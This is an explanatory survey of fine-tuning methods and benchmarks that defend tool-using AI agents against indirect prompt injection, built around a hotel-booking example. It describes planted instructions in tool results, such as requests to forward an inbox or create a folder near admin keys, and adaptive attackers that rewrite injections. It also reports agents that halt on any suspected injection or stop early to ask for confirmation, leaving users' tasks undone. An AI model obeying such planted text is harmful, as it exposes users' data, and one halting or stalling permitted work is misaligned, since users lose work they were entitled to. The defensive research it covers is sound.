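# Training AI agents on synthesized tool-use trajectories that contain prompt injections

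## Tool-using agents and instructions planted in what they read

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the text they return. The tools might search an inbox, open a web page, query a database or pay a bill. People other than the user write much of the returned text, and any of them can slip in an instruction. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants there so that the agent will follow it as though the user had given it.

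One defense is to fine-tune the model. Developers synthesize multi-step records of an agent using tools, plant instructions in some of the tool results, and train the model further on versions in which the agent carries on with the user's task. Much depends on which action they treat as correct after an injection, and on whether an agent can score well on their tests by abandoning the task.

### The agent loop

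A run begins with everything the model has in front of it before it acts: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, call this starting state s0 and write the whole run, or trajectory, as

s0, a1, s1, a2, s2, ..., s(n−1), an

Each *a* is an action, and each *s* after the first is a tool result. Every action is a tool call except the last, *aₙ*, which is the closing reply to the user. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an action can also contain free text, such as reasoning, alongside its tool calls, and the run ends at the first action that calls no tool.

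The model reads the entire sequence so far to produce each action. An instruction that arrives in s3 therefore stays in the context for a4 and every action after it.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to book the cheaper of two hotels quoted in the inbox and send Dana the confirmation. Without any planted instructions, the agent takes seven actions.

| Action | Tool result |
|---|---|
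| a1: search the inbox | s1: a list of messages, two quotes among them |
| a2: read quote A | s2: the price at hotel A |
| a3: read quote B | s3: a higher price at hotel B |
| a4: book hotel A | s4: a notice that the booking needs a code, which the hotel has mailed |
| a5: read the code the hotel mailed | s5: the code |
| a6: confirm with the code | s6: the confirmation |
| a7: write to Dana | s7: a notice that the message went out |

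The run ends with a8, a one-line reply to the user. The reply changes nothing in the inbox or at the hotel and is not included in the count of seven.

Now suppose quote B also contains a request to forward the inbox to an outside address. The request appears in s3, and the correct next action is still a4, booking hotel A.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker can touch

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "indirect prompt injection" for this situation. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to the conversation could steer the model by placing text where the model was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. An attacker can leave the text on a public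 web page, where it can be hidden from human readers, or email it to an assistant that reads mail.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the lack of any formal way for a language model to tell instructions from data. The model receives the user's request and the body of quote B as one stream of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the architecture doesn't force the model to treat the parts differently.

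Papers on the subject mostly share a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can alter outside content such as emails, documents and database records, but not the user's request, the system instructions, the tools' code or the model's parameters. The altered content has no effect unless the agent opens it during its task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) further assumes that when the attacker wants a particular tool call, the agent has that tool. Otherwise some attacks would fail because the tool was missing, and their failure would be wrongly credited to the defense. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user is benign and treats every tool result as suspect, since the defender doesn't know in advance which tool an attacker has reached.

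Researchers agree less about how much of a tool result the attacker should be allowed to write. He and colleagues allow arbitrary content in the results the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues object that this overstates what real attackers can do, and they restrict the attacker to places that an outsider could plausibly reach. The choice affects training as well as testing. If the planted text is in the main body of an honest owner's page, the model has little evidence of whether the owner or an intruder wrote it.

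Assumptions about what the attacker knows also vary. Many tests use static attacks, in which the text is fixed in advance. He et al. also consider an attacker who knows the technical details of the defense, watches how the defended agent behaves, and revises the text accordingly.

### Why stopping is a failure

Refusal is well regarded in AI safety because it is often the right response to jailbreaking, where the user tries to talk a model into helping with something harmful. With an indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and still needs their task done, such as booking a hotel. He et al. say that a defense must preserve "task integrity", meaning that the agent completes the user's task, rejects the injected one, and behaves normally when there is no attack.

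*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, draws the same line and turns it into a formula. If the goal is harmful, the agent should refuse. If the goal is benign and the hazard is in the environment, the agent should avoid the hazard and finish, which the paper calls safe continuation. The score for a run in the benign case is a product,

r = rc × rs

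where rc, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent completed the task, and rs is 1 if no forbidden event occurred and 0 otherwise. An agent that quits on reading quote B has rs = 1 but rc = 0. If instead it books the room and forwards the inbox, rc is 1 and rs is 0. Both agents score nothing.

A cruder policy of carrying on while ignoring every instruction in a tool result would fail at s4 of the hotel run. The notice there tells the agent to fetch a code from the inbox and enter it, and the agent can't complete the booking without doing so. Dhouib and colleagues use mailed codes as an example of instructions that legitimately arrive through tools. The agent has to follow the notice in s4 and disregard the request in s3, although neither comes from the user. The difference is whether the action serves the task that the user set.

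### Four measures

Benign utility is the share of clean runs in which the agent completes the user's task. Utility under attack is the same measure for attacked runs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected task. Safe task completion is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and does not carry out the injected one.

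ASR tends to appear in headlines, but it can be badly misleading on its own. In an example with made-up numbers, three agents each attempt the hotel task 100 times with the planted request in quote B. The first has no defense, the second halts at anything that looks like an injection, and the third has learned to carry on with the task.

| Out of 100 attacked runs | No defense | Halts | Carries on |
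|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the inbox and completes the booking | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Forwards the inbox, no completed booking | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Completes the booking, forwards nothing | 45 | 3 | 78 |
| Does neither | 15 | 95 | 18 |
| **ASR** | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| **Utility under attack** | 75% | 5% | 81% |
| **Safe task completion** | 45% | 3% | 78% |

The halting agent has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the three, but it leaves 95 of 100 users without a room. Dhouib and colleagues warn that an agent that ends the run early gets a low ASR while failing at its task, because the attack has fewer chances to work. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) makes the same point about overly restrictive defenses.

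Measuring benign utility as well may not reveal the problem. If the second agent halts only at injections, its clean runs are unaffected and its benign utility may be as high as any other agent's. An agent that halts at any instruction does lose benign utility, because it also stops at the hotel's notice about the code. An agent can also have a low ASR because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after they have begun to follow the injection.

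Papers also differ in how they define "utility under attack", which matters when comparing their results. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects, which makes the measure close to safe task completion. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, like He and colleagues, count any attacked run in which the agent completes the user's task. For the undefended agent above, utility under attack is 45% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

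### Ways of training the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a context and a target text, and raises the probability of the target token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For an agent, the context is the run so far and the target is the next action. Training lowers the quantity

−log P(ai | s0, a1, s1, ..., s(i−1))

which is zero when the model gives the target action a probability of one, and grows as that probability falls. With the poisoned s3 in the context, the target would be a4, the booking. The loss never mentions forwarding the inbox; forwarding becomes less likely only because booking becomes more likely. Dhouib and colleagues caution that targets from an outside source, as opposed to the model's own output, can pull the model away from its original behavior.

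Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same context, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, the preferred response might book hotel A, while the rejected one follows a planted instruction to forward the inbox. Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO gives the model explicit examples of what to avoid. But because DPO optimizes only the relative likelihood, the model can improve on this objective by making the rejected response less likely, without getting any better at booking the hotel.

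In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely, so no target text is needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a common variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and training compares each reward with the group's average. If one hotel run in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful run gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed run gets −0.25. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies this method to tool-using agents, with a single reward for the whole run. It masks the tokens of the tool results so that training reinforces or discourages only the text the model wrote. Without the mask, the model would also learn to imitate tool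 responses.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two models' predictions of the next token, q and p, it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

with the sum running over all possible tokens v. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If q puts 0.9 on "book" and 0.1 on "forward" while p puts 0.5 on each, the divergence from q to p is about 0.37 in natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. In GRPO a KL term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Dhouib and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much a defense has changed a model's answers to harmless questions, and they also use it as a training loss in its own right.

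### Three benchmarks

Researchers test the resulting agents mainly on ready-made collections of tasks and attacks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, date from 2024. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a third, *AgentDyn*, to correct what they saw as flaws in the other two. The table gives their averages for tools and steps per task.

| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
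| User tasks | 17 | 97 | 60 |
| Injected tasks | 62 | 27 | 28 |
| Attacked cases | 1,054 | 629 | 560 |
| Tools per user task | 2 | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Steps per user task | 1 | 3.49 | 7.10 |

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, paired each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. Thirty of the instructions are for direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and 32 are for stealing data. The test covers a single step. It assumes the agent has made the right first call, gives it a prewritten tool result containing the instruction, and records what the agent does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. Data theft takes two calls, so GPT-4 simulates the result of the first, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends the data out. A second version of the full set puts a fixed phrase before each instruction to reinforce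 it. An agent that always stops would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that InjecAgent cannot measure utility because its tool calls are predetermined.

AgentDojo has the agent carry out whole tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. These contain emails, calendars, files and accounts, with placeholders for attack text. The agent has to choose its own tools and chain them together, and the longest tasks take up to 18 calls. The benchmark pairs user tasks with injected tasks within each environment, which yields 629 cases in the first version; Bhagwatkar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues work with a later count of 949. A short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task by inspecting its reply and comparing the environment before and after the run, and another program checks whether the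 attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Li and colleagues criticize AgentDojo because an agent could plan nearly all of its tasks from the request alone. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, and tool results rarely contain helpful instructions. A defense can therefore do well by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore everything it reads.

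AgentDyn removes that shortcut because every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction, often involving a mailed one-time code like the hotel's. Its three suites cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 20 user tasks in each. The attack text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as in a page's advertising banner. The sandbox follows AgentDojo's framework, runs each task from start to finish, and measures benign utility, utility under attack and ASR. Agents frequently stopped early to ask the user for confirmation when an unforeseen step came up, so Li and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling them to complete every task without asking.

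## Single-turn injected examples and what they leave out

The first developers to fine-tune models against indirect injection used single-turn examples rather than agent runs. In these examples, the model reads once, writes once and stops. Each one contained an instruction from a trusted person, a piece of outside text with a second instruction inserted, and a reply that answers only the trusted instruction. Single-turn examples cost far less to make than agent runs, and models trained on them resist injections better as agents than one might expect.

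### From BIPIA to SecAlign

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called BIPIA and used its training portion to fine-tune a defense. One of their examples asks for a summary of a news article that has an instruction planted at the beginning, middle or end. Two special tokens mark the boundaries of the article, a line in the prompt reminds the model not to obey anything between them, and the target is an ordinary summary. The loss is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applied to the whole reply:

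L_SFT = −log p(y | x) = −Σj log p(yj | x, y1, ..., y(j−1))

Here x is the full input, planted instruction included, y is the target reply and yj is its j-th token.

Yi and colleagues took the target replies from three sources: the benchmark's reference answers, the model's own answers to the same prompts without the injection, and GPT-4's answers to those clean prompts. Training on any of the three cut the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, from 15.3% to below 2%. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.2 to 1.7 with the reference answers, compared with 4.3 with its own answers and 4.6 with GPT-4's.

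Yi and colleagues had designed their malicious instructions by hand. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) instead took them from a public instruction-following dataset. It attacked an example by appending the instruction from another, randomly chosen example to its data. Half of the examples stayed clean, a quarter received the bare instruction, and a quarter received a fake reply followed by the instruction, to make the original task look finished. Examples with no data part were left unchanged. The target was always the dataset's reply to the trusted instruction, and training again used SFT. At test time, a front end separated instruction from data with reserved tokens and deleted any imitations of those tokens from the data. On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, hand-written attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective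 string of characters, still succeeded in 58% and 56% of cases, respectively.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. They wanted the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore any that conflict with or are unrelated to them. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model on the answer to the whole request. To teach it to ignore the others, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

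Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They built their examples of indirect injection from records of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to confuse the first, and this second model wrote instructions into the search results. These examples contained a tool result, but the training target was still the answer that followed it, which was the original answer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) later introduced IH-Challenge, another dataset for training the same ordering of instructions.

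*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) kept StruQ's way of building inputs and changed the loss. Each example contains an input, the desired reply, and the reply an attacker would want. The attacker's reply is already available because the injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, which has its own answer. *SecAlign* trained on these triples with direct preference optimization (DPO).

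### The two losses on one example

Suppose the trusted instruction asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data consists of the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Call this input x. The desirable reply y⁺ is an omelette recipe, and the undesirable reply y⁻ is a paragraph on yoga. SFT minimizes −log p(y⁺ | x) and has no term for y⁻. DPO minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x)] )

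where πθ is the model in training, πref is a frozen copy of the model at the start, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that SecAlign sets to 0.1. Each ratio compares the current probability of a reply with its probability before training. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for the starting model and for three ways in which training might change it.

| | log p(recipe) | log p(yoga) | SFT loss | DPO loss |
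|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −40 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Recipe up, yoga unchanged | −50 | −40 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Recipe up a little, yoga far down | −55 | −80 | 55 | 0.011 |
| Both down, yoga further | −65 | −85 | 65 | 0.018 |

In the third row, for instance, the recipe has gained 5 and the yoga answer has lost 40. The difference is 45, multiplying by β gives 4.5, and −log σ(4.5) is about 0.011.

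The second row has the lowest SFT loss, yet the yoga answer is still more likely than the recipe. Chen and colleagues argue for DPO because of this weakness. A classifier has few possible outputs, so training it toward the right one also makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L replies of length L, so making one more likely may barely lower the probability of another. This argument is weaker for the opening words, where the recipe and the yoga answer compete directly for probability, but the measurements support it. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesirable reply was about −140 after StruQ's training and as low as −300 after SecAlign's. The strongest optimized attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

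The last row shows the opposite weakness. Its DPO loss is almost as low as in the row above, even though the recipe has become less likely than at the start.

### The case that single-turn data is enough

The optimistic view is that a model only needs to learn to treat outside text as data, not as instructions. The chat template labels this text as data, whether it is the name of a dish or the fourth result in a hotel search. If training teaches the model what the label means, the lesson should carry over to any task where the label appears. Instruction datasets cover thousands of subjects, so they may teach this better than a few simulated inboxes would.

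In an early test of this idea, Wallace and colleagues left injections through tools other than browsing out of their training data. Robustness rose by up to 34% on the types of attack they held out, which also included jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran a much fuller test in *Meta-SecAlign*. They first applied the SecAlign recipe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran the resulting model on AgentDojo. ASR was 0%, but benign utility fell from 59.8% before training to 6.2%. Ordinary tests barely showed this loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same model's score fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%.

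The problem came partly from the position of the injections. SecAlign always puts them at the end of the data, so a model can do well in training by ignoring whatever instruction comes last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system prompt that already contains instructions. A model that had learned to ignore the last instruction therefore ignored the request and returned an empty reply. This was a more extreme version of the failure in the hotel example, where the agent halted.

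Chen and colleagues made two changes. They put 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end; the other 10% used the fake-reply format, which has to come last. They also had the undefended model write both the desirable reply, by answering the clean input, and the undesirable one, by answering the injected instruction alone. This gave 19,157 preference pairs, none containing a tool call. Training the 70B model on them took seven hours on eight GPUs.

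Self-written replies and varied injection positions were both needed. AgentDojo utility was 15.5% with self-written replies but injections only at the end, and also 15.5% with varied positions but replies from an old OpenAI model. Combining the two changes raised it to 84.5%. Replies from GPT-5 gave 57.7% and a higher attack success rate, so the replies' similarity to the model's own output seems to matter, not just their quality.

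The table shows each model before and after this training, on the agent benchmarks that Chen and colleagues ran for all four.

| Model | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% | 53.8% → 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 22.9% → 2.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% | 1.0% → 0% |
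| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% | 3.3% → 1.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B's large gain in utility is peculiar to that model. Before training, it often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating calls. The training happened to fix both problems, though Chen and colleagues could not establish why. The other three models completed one or two fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks after training, which is probably a better guide to the method's effect on utility. On WASP, a web-navigation benchmark, the 70B model's utility fell from 62.2% to 59.5%, a difference of one task in 37, and no attack achieved its goal.

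In the AgentDojo runs, Chen and colleagues also repeated the user's request after each tool result, which helps any model resist injections. Without this reminder, the defended 70B model still had an attack success rate of 2.3% and a utility of 79.4%.

Two smaller experiments test more directly whether the model treats data as data. In one, the 70B model had to rewrite 804 commands more concisely without carrying them out. The undefended version did this 19.8% of the time and the defended version 78.9%. In the other, the model read news articles with two to ten rewordings of the same injected instruction in the middle, a position where injections never appeared in its training. The defense reduced ASR from 52.9% to zero.

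Training on single-turn examples therefore does transfer to agents, at least against attacks fixed in advance, though attackers who adapt to the defended model still succeed. The transfer isn't specific to DPO. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained on the same kind of single-turn data with a different loss and measured an ASR of 4.7% on AgentDojo. Any argument for training on whole runs has to rest on something these benchmarks test little or not at all.

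### What a single-turn pair cannot express

There are four candidates, and the evidence for them is uneven.

After an injection, an agent's correct action often depends on results it collected earlier. In the hotel run, booking hotel A at a4 is right only because the price in s2 is lower than in s3. A single-turn reply depends on one instruction and one piece of data. It is also prose, so single-turn training includes no tool calls whose arguments come from a result two steps back.

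This gap in the data appears to do little harm on short tasks. The defended Llama-3.3-70B completed the user's task in 79.5% of AgentDojo's attacked runs, against 84.5% of clean ones, so it could usually continue the task after an injection. AgentDojo's tasks average only 3.49 steps by Li and colleagues' count and 4.19 by Mou and colleagues', so these results do not show whether the same holds over 15 steps.

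The model also has to ignore the planted request in s3 five times, from a4 through a8, while a single-turn example ends after one reply. If the model had an independent 1% chance of giving in at each action, its chance of giving in at least once would be about 5% over five actions and 14% over fifteen. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, but a small failure rate per action could still add up over a long run.

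Mou and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that injections work better when the agent meets them earlier in a run, as expected if more remaining steps meant more opportunities. Other explanations are possible. For example, an agent may be easier to divert before it has made much progress. They also tested general-purpose models, not models trained on single-turn injected examples. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. AgentDojo and WASP put the injection in one untrusted message, and the paper did not test injections that reinforce one another across several. Its closest test repeated instructions in a news article, but it involved one document and one reply.

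An injected instruction may also take effect only several steps after the agent reads it. Suppose quote B asked the agent to cc an outside address on the message to Dana. Actions a4, a5 and a6 would be the same whether or not the agent had accepted the request, and only a7 would differ. The recipe and the yoga answer differ almost from the first word, so DPO can train the model on that difference directly. Pairs like this don't cover an instruction that the model accepts now and carries out three steps later.

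This point is only an argument. AgentDojo's checks would catch the harm at the end of such a run, but Chen and colleagues do not report delayed attacks separately, so the average could hide a weakness there. As an analogy, *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026) describes a benchmark that turns single-turn harmful tasks into multi-turn attack sequences, and finds that agents become substantially less safe. Because the harm there lies in the tasks themselves rather than in text planted in a tool result, the finding makes the worry about delayed injections more plausible but does not confirm it.

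The last candidate is legitimate guidance that arrives through the same channel as the attack, such as the hotel's notice in s4. In StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, the correct response to an instruction inserted in the data is always to ignore it. Wallace and colleagues recognized the problem. Their example of an instruction worth following is a web page link that invites the reader to click for a basketball score. But in training they treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as one to ignore, and left a finer rule to future work.

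The training data clearly has this bias, given how its makers built it. It is harder to tell from the results above how much the bias hurts an agent, because AgentDojo, unlike AgentDyn, seldom requires an agent to follow instructions in tool results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the system already knows which inputs to trust, and that it offers no protection when the agent must work out which inputs to follow.

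This limitation comes more from the labels than from the single-turn format. A developer could write a single-turn example in which the user asks for help with a booking, the data contains the hotel's directions, and the target response follows them. Such examples would remove the blanket rule, but they would still leave out the harder judgment in s4, where the agent has to see that the code is needed because of what it has just tried to do. Better labels cannot close the other three gaps, which come from having only one reply.

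A study could settle much of this by training one copy of a model on single-turn pairs and another on full runs, with similar amounts of data. None of the five papers from BIPIA to *Meta-SecAlign* makes this comparison.

### The first tool-call datasets

By 2025 researchers were building safety datasets out of tool calls, but the runs in them were short. Mou and colleagues compare two of these datasets with their own training set, which averages 14.85 steps and 18.96 available tools per task. AgentAlign averages 2.68 steps and covers only harmful requests from users. ToolSafety, by Xie and colleagues, also includes attacks that arrive through the environment, and averages 1.89 steps and 3.39 available tools.

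A typical ToolSafety task has fewer than two steps, so an injection in the first tool result leaves room for about one more action. That is enough to show an agent declining to make a bad call, but not to show most of what happens in the hotel run.

ToolSafety also had a somewhat different aim. According to Mou and colleagues, its environmental attacks mainly involve unsafe outside content that leads a model to write something harmful, rather than planted instructions that redirect its actions during a harmless task. A language model simulated the tools, and the dataset contains finished trajectories for SFT. Developers can train a model to imitate these trajectories, but they don't get a working environment where the model could try a different action and see the result.

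## Planting injections in recorded agent runs

The easiest way to get complete agent runs with injections is to edit existing ones. A developer takes records of an agent completing tasks, writes an instruction into some of the tool results, and leaves everything else unchanged. The recorded agent never saw the instruction, so its next action serves as an example of carrying on with the user's task.

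### One insertion, five targets

The developer picks a tool result si and an instruction p, and forms

s̃i = si ⊕ p

where ⊕ means inserting p somewhere in the text. The correct next action, written with a star, stays what it was in the recording:

a*(i+1) = a(i+1)

In the hotel run, s̃3 is quote B with the planted request. The targets a4 to a8 don't change, so one insertion yields five training steps in which the request is in the model's context and the model is trained to act as if it weren't.

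| Part of the hotel run | Changed by the insertion? | Counted in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| s0: system prompt, tools, user's request | No | No |
| a1 to a3: search the inbox, read both quotes | No | Yes |
| s1, s2: message list, quote A | No | No |
| s̃3: quote B with the planted request | Yes | No |
| a4: book hotel A | No | Yes |
| s4 to s7: notice, code, confirmation, receipt | No | No |
| a5 to a8: read the code, confirm, write to Dana, reply | No | Yes |

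The last column is the loss mask. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains agents on 30,395 tool-use runs, gives the standard form of the loss for one run:

L = −Σ log πθ(zi | z1, ..., z(i−1)), summed over i in A(z)

Here z is the whole run as one string of tokens and A(z) is the set of positions that hold the agent's own tokens.

Suppose that before training, the model gives the booking a probability of 0.9 after the clean quote and 0.3 after the planted one. The loss at a4 is then 0.11 with the clean quote and 1.20 with the planted one. The training signal is therefore strongest at the steps where the planted text changed the model's behavior, and nobody has to label those steps.

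In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) rejected the mask for ordinary agent training and trained models on the tool results in terminal sessions as well as on the actions. Right after SFT, these models scored about the same as models trained on actions alone. After further reinforcement learning, the 4B model trained on both solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks at the first attempt, against 5.6% for the one trained on actions alone. An 8B model trained on both did slightly worse than its actions-only counterpart at the first attempt but better over 16 attempts. In an injected run, training on tool results would also train the model to write injections. A developer could exclude just the planted words from the loss, but Zhang and colleagues worked on ordinary terminal tasks and did not test this.

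### Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning step by step

Wang and colleagues start from this construction and add written reasoning to the target. They call the method Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning (SRFT).

Wang and colleagues took their recordings from *TOUCAN*, a collection of 1.5 million runs by Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025). Three models produced the runs using real tools on nearly 500 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Wang and colleagues selected 402 user tasks that need several tool calls: 155 involve booking hotels, 100 downloading web articles, 91 using a Minecraft encyclopedia, 32 using the Windows command line and 24 sending email.

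They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each server's tool list and asked it for short malicious instructions, each paired with the exact tool call the attacker wants. This produced 38 injected tasks, seven to nine per server, all naming tools the agent has. They added an opening phrase to each instruction from a pool of 750 collected in earlier injection research. Wang and colleagues also planted 285 ordinary user requests from other TOUCAN runs in the same way, so that the injected text would not always look malicious.

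For each tool result, the program inserted an injection with probability 0.5, at a random position such as the beginning, middle or end. In the finished data, about 38% of tool results contain one. The dataset has 3,698 trajectories and 22,339 assistant steps, or about six steps per trajectory. Many trajectories are close copies of each other. On every server, the number of trajectories per user task is the number of malicious tasks plus two. The hotel server, for example, has 155 user tasks and 7 malicious tasks, which gives 155 × 9 = 1,395 trajectories. The whole dataset is built from only 402 distinct user tasks, so its size is a poor measure of its variety.

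Next, the model to be trained reads each attacked history and proposes three actions. These actions are not executed and serve to expose the mistakes this particular model tends to make.

Claude then receives the history, the planted text and its location, the recorded action, and the three proposals. It writes a reflection in three short paragraphs. The first states the situation and the user's goal, the second identifies the injection and explains why it is malicious, and the third argues for the recorded action and describes what the bad proposals could lead to. Reflections average 396 tokens, and one precedes every action in the training data.

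In a worked example from the article downloader, the planted instruction was to create a new folder where the administrator's login keys are kept. The model first proposed creating the folder, then asking the user whether to create it, and finally reporting the instruction as a requirement still to be met. In the reflection, Claude rejected all three. It objected to asking the user because doing so presents a stranger's instruction as a legitimate one.

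Writing Hi for the attacked history before step i, Ci for the reflection and ai for the recorded action, the loss is

L = −log P(Ci, ai | Hi) = −log P(Ci | Hi) − log P(ai | Hi, Ci)

The first term trains the model to write the analysis from the history alone, although Claude had been told where the injection was. The second trains it to take the recorded action after writing the analysis. The first term covers many more tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that this kind of loss gives every target token the same weight, whether it belongs to the action or to filler in the thinking. A 40-token booking call, for example, would make up about 9% of a target with a reflection of average length.

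### Results against fixed attacks

Wang and colleagues trained three models and ran them on AgentDojo with its default attack.

| Model | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.59% → 1.26% | 27.84% → 37.11% | 23.08% → 29.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.97% → 1.05% | 60.82% → 51.55% | 50.47% → 46.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.85% → 0.84% | 57.73% → 50.52% | 50.58% → 49.21% |

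ASR fell to around 1% for all three models, but Llama completed nine more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than before, and Qwen3-8B completed nine fewer. A likely reason is that Llama was poor at using tools and learned how from the recordings, while the Qwen models had less to learn and training disrupted habits that already worked. Dhouib and colleagues measured how much training shifted another model, Gemma, on harmless questions. Its predictions moved by a KL divergence of about 0.044 after SFT on 5,000 injected runs and about 0.029 after DPO on the same runs.

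The table may even understate what Qwen3-8B lost, because a limit on thinking length probably held back the untrained model more than the trained one. Wang and colleagues stopped the model's thinking at 512 tokens and added a closing phrase, which brought the maximum to 532. The untrained model's median was 532, so the limit cut it off at least half the time. The trained model's median was 364.

On the same Llama model, Meta-SecAlign's single-turn training reached an ASR of 0.95%, slightly lower than SRFT's, with a benign utility of 23.71%. Training on recorded runs therefore gave no extra security against fixed attacks. It did increase the number of completed tasks, but some or all of that gain could have come from training on examples of competent tool use. Training on the same TOUCAN runs without injections would have shown whether it did, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.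 The trained Llama stayed close to the original on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

Most of the protection depends on the model writing its analysis. With thinking switched off, the trained Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 14.33%, not far below the untrained model's 16.97%. Part of the reason may be that the model was unfamiliar with acting without a reflection first, since training always included one. The Qwen models were also given a system prompt addition asking for the analysis, but this cannot explain the result by itself, because adding it to the untrained Qwen3-8B only lowered ASR to 14.75%.

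### Plain imitation against a trained attacker

To test whether the reflections matter, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same attacked runs without them. They then tested it with RL-Hammer, a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to rewrite injections until the target follows them. They trained a separate attacker against each model for 20 epochs and scored each attacker on the same 100 InjecAgent cases, which were held out from the attackers' training.

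| Model under attack | ASR at the last epoch |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SRFT | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, undefended | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, recorded actions only | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reflections without the comparison of actions | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SRFT | 17.0% |

After plain SFT on the attacked runs, Qwen3-8B was as vulnerable to this attacker as it was without training. More surprisingly, having the model restate the goal and point out the injection did not help either. Only the full reflection, which also compares the recorded action with the model's own proposals, lowered the attack success rate, and the 43-point gap is too large to attribute to chance on 100 cases.

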